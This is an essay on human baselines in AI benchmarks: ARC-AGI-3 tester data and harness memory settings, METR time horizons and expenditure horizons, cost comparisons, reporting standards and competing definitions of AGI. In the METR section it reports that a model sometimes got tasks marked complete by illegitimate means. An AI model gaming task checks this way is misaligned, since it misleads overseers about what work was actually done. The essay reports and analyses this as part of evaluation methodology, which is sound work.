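None of these conditions is a neutral basis for comparison. The ten-second row is relevant to a shop that needs an answer while the customer waits, and the second row is relevant to someone filing a tax return. Removing every limit wouldn't make the comparison neutral either, since a person with endless paper and time could carry out the program's own calculations. The table also leaves out the accountant's years of study and the developer's spending on the training run, which is spread over all the program's users.

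### The people behind the ARC-AGI-3 score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games on a coloured grid. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve all the games, while the best model at the time scored 0.5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on one version of the test and 99.9% on another.

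The foundation got the human figures by inviting members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, once each, and testers asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people had finished it independently.

"Humans can solve 100%" therefore means that at least one person finished each game, not that most people did. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of twelve finished the game sp80. A group can solve nearly every game even when most individual attempts fail. If ten people each have a 42% chance of finishing a game, there is about a 96% chance that at least two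 of them will.

The scoring adds another selection, because the baseline for each level is the median number of moves among only the people who completed it. A model's score for a level is found by dividing the baseline by the model's number of moves and squaring the result. If the baseline is 10 moves and the model takes 20, it gets 25%. The score is capped slightly above what a model would get for matching the baseline, and later levels count for more.

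A total of 62.7% is therefore hard to interpret by itself. A model that finished every level with 26% more moves than the baseline would get that score, but so could one that matched the baseline in some games and scored zero in the rest. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the estimate is plausible because 58% of attempts failed. A model can play these games better than a typical member of the public and still score well below 100%.

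### What each version lets the model remember

The two scores for Astra come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model each position, passes its move to the game and controls what information the model gets on the next turn.

With the foundation's Standard harness, a model can carry forward notes it chooses to write. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped text with summaries, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

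The Provider Adapter harness, which the foundation now reports alongside the Standard one, allows both. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results at six levels of reasoning effort. They ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% on the Provider Adapter. The same model's score therefore depended heavily on its reasoning effort setting and on what it could remember.

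Neither the Provider Adapter nor the Standard harness exactly matches the conditions of the human test. The Provider Adapter is closer in one respect, because it preserves the model's text between moves, and the testers also kept their memories. A person whose memory was wiped after each move would do terribly. But the testers' memories faded, whereas the preserved text does not, and they had no scratch pad. The Standard harness takes away the memory between moves that every person has, but it gives the model a notebook, which the testers lacked.

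The Standard harness remains useful for comparing models because it treats them all alike. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a misleading comparison spread in September, including through TNW's own coverage. The comparison set Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

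A harness can also contain human problem-solving. Researchers at Duke University built one around Claude Opus 4.6 after studying a few public games. In a variant of one game, the harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in another game the score stayed at 0%. The researchers deserve part of the credit for the first result, because their strategy happened to suit that game.

On the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is strong evidence that it learns these games from less experience than people do. But the score depends only on moves, so a model can think for as long as its budget allows before each one, and the searches it runs in its reasoning don't lower its score. The foundation chose moves so that it could compare people and machines on one scale, and it acknowledges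 that data, time, computation and risk are also resources.

The ranking is different when the resource is money. The foundation paid its testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. At the 42% success rate on the public games, that comes to roughly $35 for each game finished, including the $5 bonus. The foundation tested Astra on the 55 games of the semi-private set, and the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $342 a game. Those games are harder than the public ones, so the human cost would be somewhat higher, but people were probably still several times cheaper. ARC Prize suggests that a closer comparison is the electricity equivalent of a tester's brain, which it prices at 0.067 cents a game. That figure isn't very comparable to the price of a model's output, which also pays for chips, buildings and staff.

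### Working time as a unit

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, uses people as a ruler. In the method that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced, experts first do the tasks, or someone estimates how long they would need. The model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. In a simple form, the curve is

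p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks. When t equals h, the chance is one half. A horizon of 12 hours doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours, and METR gives it no deadline matched to the person's.

It also doesn't mean that the model can take over a person's 12-hour jobs. If b is 1 and the horizon is 12 hours, the model succeeds 80% of the time on three-hour tasks, but reaches 98% only on tasks of about 15 minutes. METR (2026) warned in January that some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or more.

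The unit worked well while tasks were short. METR could pay several experts to do a one-hour task and use their average. This gets expensive for long tasks, and METR (2026) reported that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. Even measured times vary widely between people, so the choice of average matters. If one engineer takes 4 hours and another takes 16, the geometric mean, which METR uses, is 8 hours and the ordinary mean is 10. METR calculated that using ordinary means would increase its task lengths by about 25% on average. In March, METR (2026) added that correcting for noise in the human times might cut the best models' horizons by around 30%, though it couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

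The tasks also became too easy for the newest models. A model's horizon can be estimated only if it fails some tasks, and the newest models failed very few. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with that set of tasks.

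GPT-5.6 Sol's measured time horizon depended mostly on how to score cheating, meaning attempts in which the model got a task marked as complete by illegitimate means. METR (2026) obtained 11.3 hours by counting these attempts as failures, 71 hours by leaving them out, and more than 270 hours by counting them as successes. It didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. By then, nobody could use the horizon to judge how the model compared with a skilled person.

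The unit also leaves out human failure. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR recorded how often people failed, but it averages the times of those who succeeded and usually reports horizons at fixed success rates. Suppose 40% of the engineers who try a ten-hour task complete it, and a model completes it 45% of the time. The model is more reliable than the engineers, but the task is still beyond its 50% horizon. In this respect, the method can make models look worse than they are.

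Other critics think METR's measure makes models look better than they are. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's human sample is very small and biased, and that its tasks are unlike real work. A program can score them, they involve nobody else, and mistakes in them rarely have lasting consequences. METR had listed these differences itself. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the construction of the tasks but thinks it was a mistake to measure difficulty by human time. Moravec's paradox gives this objection some support. Still, among software tasks of the kind METR uses, models fail more often on those that take people longer, so human time is a reasonable measure of difficulty within that field, though a poor one for comparing fields.

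Data from ordinary work suggest the gap matters. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI. He finds that models complete much shorter tasks in this internal work than the trend implies, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026. The two horizons measure somewhat different things, because real tasks are messier and the companies chose which tasks to give their models and how to judge the results.

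METR published a new set of measurements on 20 November 2026, with much longer tasks, including some that depend on judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The models did much worse on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

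Aids such as writing and tools change a model's time horizon as much as they change a person's score. Greenblatt estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of three and a half minutes on mathematics without written steps. For Astra, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* cites the UK AI Security Institute's figure of 30 minutes on mathematics and reports similar results on its own wider set of tests. That is a large improvement in under a year, but half an hour is still a small fraction of a working week. Because the tasks differ, we can't attribute the whole gap to writing and tools, though they must account for much of it.

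### Spending the same amount on each

We can compare people and machines directly by cost. Redwood Research calculates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of the cost of human labour, and that this share has not risen as the tasks have got longer. If half the attempts fail, each success costs about 6% of the human cost, plus the cost of finding out which attempts failed. Checking may be the largest expense, since a person might need hours to review a week's worth of code.

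This calculation assumes a task with a fixed end point, but in much valuable work a little more effort always gives a slightly better result. For such work, METR (2026) proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people become more cost-effective than a machine.

METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates suggested that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR priced this work at $150 an hour, so each 1% improvement cost roughly $2,500.

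METR then let six models try to improve on the volunteers' 78th record, with up to $10,000 for each run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved the record by about 1% and 1.5%. METR stresses how uncertain the human price is, so the horizons are equally uncertain. Newer models might also do much better. But the results follow the same pattern as the accountant's table, where the program does better on a small budget and the person does better on a larger one.

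Redwood's 3% and METR's $3,300 are compatible, because a model can be extremely cheap on a task it can finish and still gain little from more spending once the easy improvements have been made.

### Reporting a human baseline

Kevin Wei and colleagues argued in 2025 that the human baselines in AI evaluations should be more rigorous and transparent. They drew up a checklist for designing, running and reporting baselines, applied it to 115 published ones, and found shortcomings at each stage. A reader who doesn't know who took the test, or under what conditions, can't tell what level of human performance a machine has beaten.

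*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what models know about chemistry and biology, has similar requirements. A developer should state how many people took the test, their qualifications and how they were recruited. It should also describe any differences between the human test and the model's, including the resources people could use, such as the internet. If the developer summarises the human scores differently from the model's, it has to justify the choice. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and give some other point of reference.

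*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three leading developers' reports from the spring of that year against this standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few details were missing from every report. The evaluations tested whether a model might help someone make a weapon, so a claim that it was "better than experts" needed a definite meaning.

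By these standards, the ARC Prize Foundation's study is unusually good. The foundation published its recruitment methods, pay, time limits and many complete games, though it gives the number of participants as 486 in one place and 458 in another. It sensibly excluded people who rushed through the games to collect bonuses, but this made the remaining group more diligent than the general public. METR's baselines are harder to assess for long tasks, because most of the human completion times are estimated rather than measured.

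### Human limits inside definitions of intelligence

Definitions of general intelligence also involve choices about resources. Three recent definitions lead to different verdicts on the same models, largely because they treat human limits differently.

François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, so a system that performs well after enormous practice may be less intelligent than one that performs fairly well after three examples. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, and as efficiently. Meeting this definition requires learning under a human limit, the small amount of experience people get. Griffiths would expect such a definition to favour people, because they had to adapt to that limit.

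It is hard to decide what counts as experience. ARC-AGI-3 avoids words, numbers and familiar symbols, and relies on ideas that people pick up early in life, such as persistent objects and simple geometry. A model may have been prepared in other ways. While solving an older ARC puzzle, Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to colours without being told the code, which suggests that it had seen such puzzles in training. Evolution and childhood prepared the human testers too, and nobody knows how to measure both kinds of preparation on one scale. ARC Prize admits that it had expected efficiency in moves to keep separating people from AI, but with Astra it no longer does. The foundation doesn't call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world mostly lacks.

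*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) instead compares machines with a well-educated adult, using tests derived from psychologists' work on human abilities. The tests cover ten areas worth 10% each, including mathematics, reasoning, working memory and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both models are now old, but the breakdown of their memory scores is informative.

| Area (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
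|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) divides these areas further. Both models got full marks for working memory with text but lost points on sounds and pictures, which, along with combinations of the two, make up 80% of the working memory score. In retrieval, they recalled things fluently but got no points for avoiding invented facts. They also got none for storing new memories, because their weights don't change after training.

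Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving each area the same weight. A system that could never retain anything new might still score 90%, and he doubts we should call it generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* uses averages in which one very low score drags down the total. GPT-5's working memory score is 43.8% with an ordinary average of its four parts but 1.9% with a geometric average, because it scored zero on the part for sounds.

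Denying that a system is intelligent because it can't store new memories seems too severe. Henry Molaison, an American who had brain surgery in 1953, could afterwards form almost no new memories of facts or events, yet he still scored above average on intelligence tests. Few people would deny that he had general intelligence, though he couldn't have learned a new profession. Whether being unable to store memories rules out intelligence or only employment depends on what we want to use the word "intelligence" for.

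The battery also treats human ability as a ceiling. A machine that calculates a million times faster than a person can get at most 10 points for speed, and it gets no points for abilities that people lack. The battery can therefore measure whether a system reaches the human level in every area it tests, but not how far the system exceeds that level. Goldfeder and colleagues' concept of superhuman adaptable intelligence has no such ceiling.

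The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and the philosopher David Danks think that AGI has already arrived. In their 2026 *Nature* article, which Johnson describes for the University of California, they require breadth across several fields and real competence in each for general intelligence. They don't require perfection, mastery of everything or a humanlike design, because no human is perfect or has mastered everything, and other designs are possible. Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

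They support this with three increasingly demanding levels of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation, where judges in one Turing test took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads. The third is revolutionary discovery, which they consider superhuman and which few people ever achieve. They think current models have reached the first two. They answer the objection that models make false statements by noting that people have false memories and biases, and the objection that models lack bodies by citing Stephen Hawking.

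The argument works against anyone who demands more of machines than any person can do. Its weakness is that nearly everyone meets some of the stricter standards. An ordinary adult can start a job knowing little about it and be competent a year later by learning from experience. The models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored zero for the memory this requires. Marcus's demand that machines be as reliable as a computer is a weaker objection, because by that standard people don't have general intelligence either.

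Chen and his co-authors also say that general intelligence may produce speed and efficiency but isn't defined by them. This is where they differ most from Chollet. They count a system as intelligent even if it had to read more than a person could in thousands of lifetimes to reach human competence, while Chollet sees that much reading as a reason for doubt. More test results won't resolve this disagreement, because both sides agree about what the system can do.

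### One person or many

One objection to all of these comparisons is that they use the wrong human, a person working unaided. People rarely do difficult work that way outside psychology laboratories. They use libraries, software and instruments, ask colleagues, and belong to institutions that catch their mistakes. On this view, a machine should have to outperform a hospital or a scientific field before we call it superhuman at medicine or science.

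The speedrun shows how much this can matter. Different volunteers cut the training time from 45 minutes to two through dozens of improvements, each starting from the latest record. METR's models also started from a record, so they benefited from all that human work when they added their 1%.

Machines can also work in groups, as in Bostrom's collective superintelligence. If a model solves a problem on 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, at least one of 20 will succeed about 88% of the time. Copies can also work day and night, and they don't each need years of training. Comparing a group of people with a single copy of a program would be the same mistake as comparing a person who has no notepad with a program that can write.

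The calculation assumes that something can recognise the right answer, so it applies to a mathematical proof that a computer can check, but not to METR's test of designing evaluations, where 20 useless designs are no better than one. It also assumes that the copies fail in different ways. People in an institution often find errors in one another's work because they have different training and interests. Copies of a model may all make the same mistake, although developers can combine different models. Results also depend on how the group is organised. Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse at the Tower of Hanoi than one, while Meyerson's program used voting to obtain more than a million correct moves.

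Allowing people their usual tools also complicates the comparison, because those tools now include language models. A person who can consult Astra will seldom do worse than Astra alone, unless they overrule it when it is right. If we always allow people the best available tools, no machine can be clearly superhuman, and we can measure only how much the person adds, which is useful to know but no longer compares people with machines.

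The right comparison depends on the question. An employer considering whether to replace one worker should compare the machine with that worker using the tools the job provides. Testing the claim that AI exceeds human science would require comparing AI with scientific communities over years, at a similar total cost, and nobody has done this.

### What a claim has to state

"Astra is superhuman at puzzle games" could become a claim that someone can check: at maximum effort, with its reasoning preserved between moves, Astra used fewer moves than the median member of the public who completed the level, on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. This is less exciting, and it still omits time and money. A complete claim would state:

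- the task, and how the researchers scored success, including attempts to cheat;
- how many people took part, how skilled they were, and whether their score represents the typical person, the best one, or only those who finished;
- how long they had, and whether they could use paper, software or other people;
- which model took part, how much reasoning it did, what it could remember between steps, and which tools and how many attempts it had;
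- what each side cost, and what the cost includes;
- how much practice each had already had with similar tasks.
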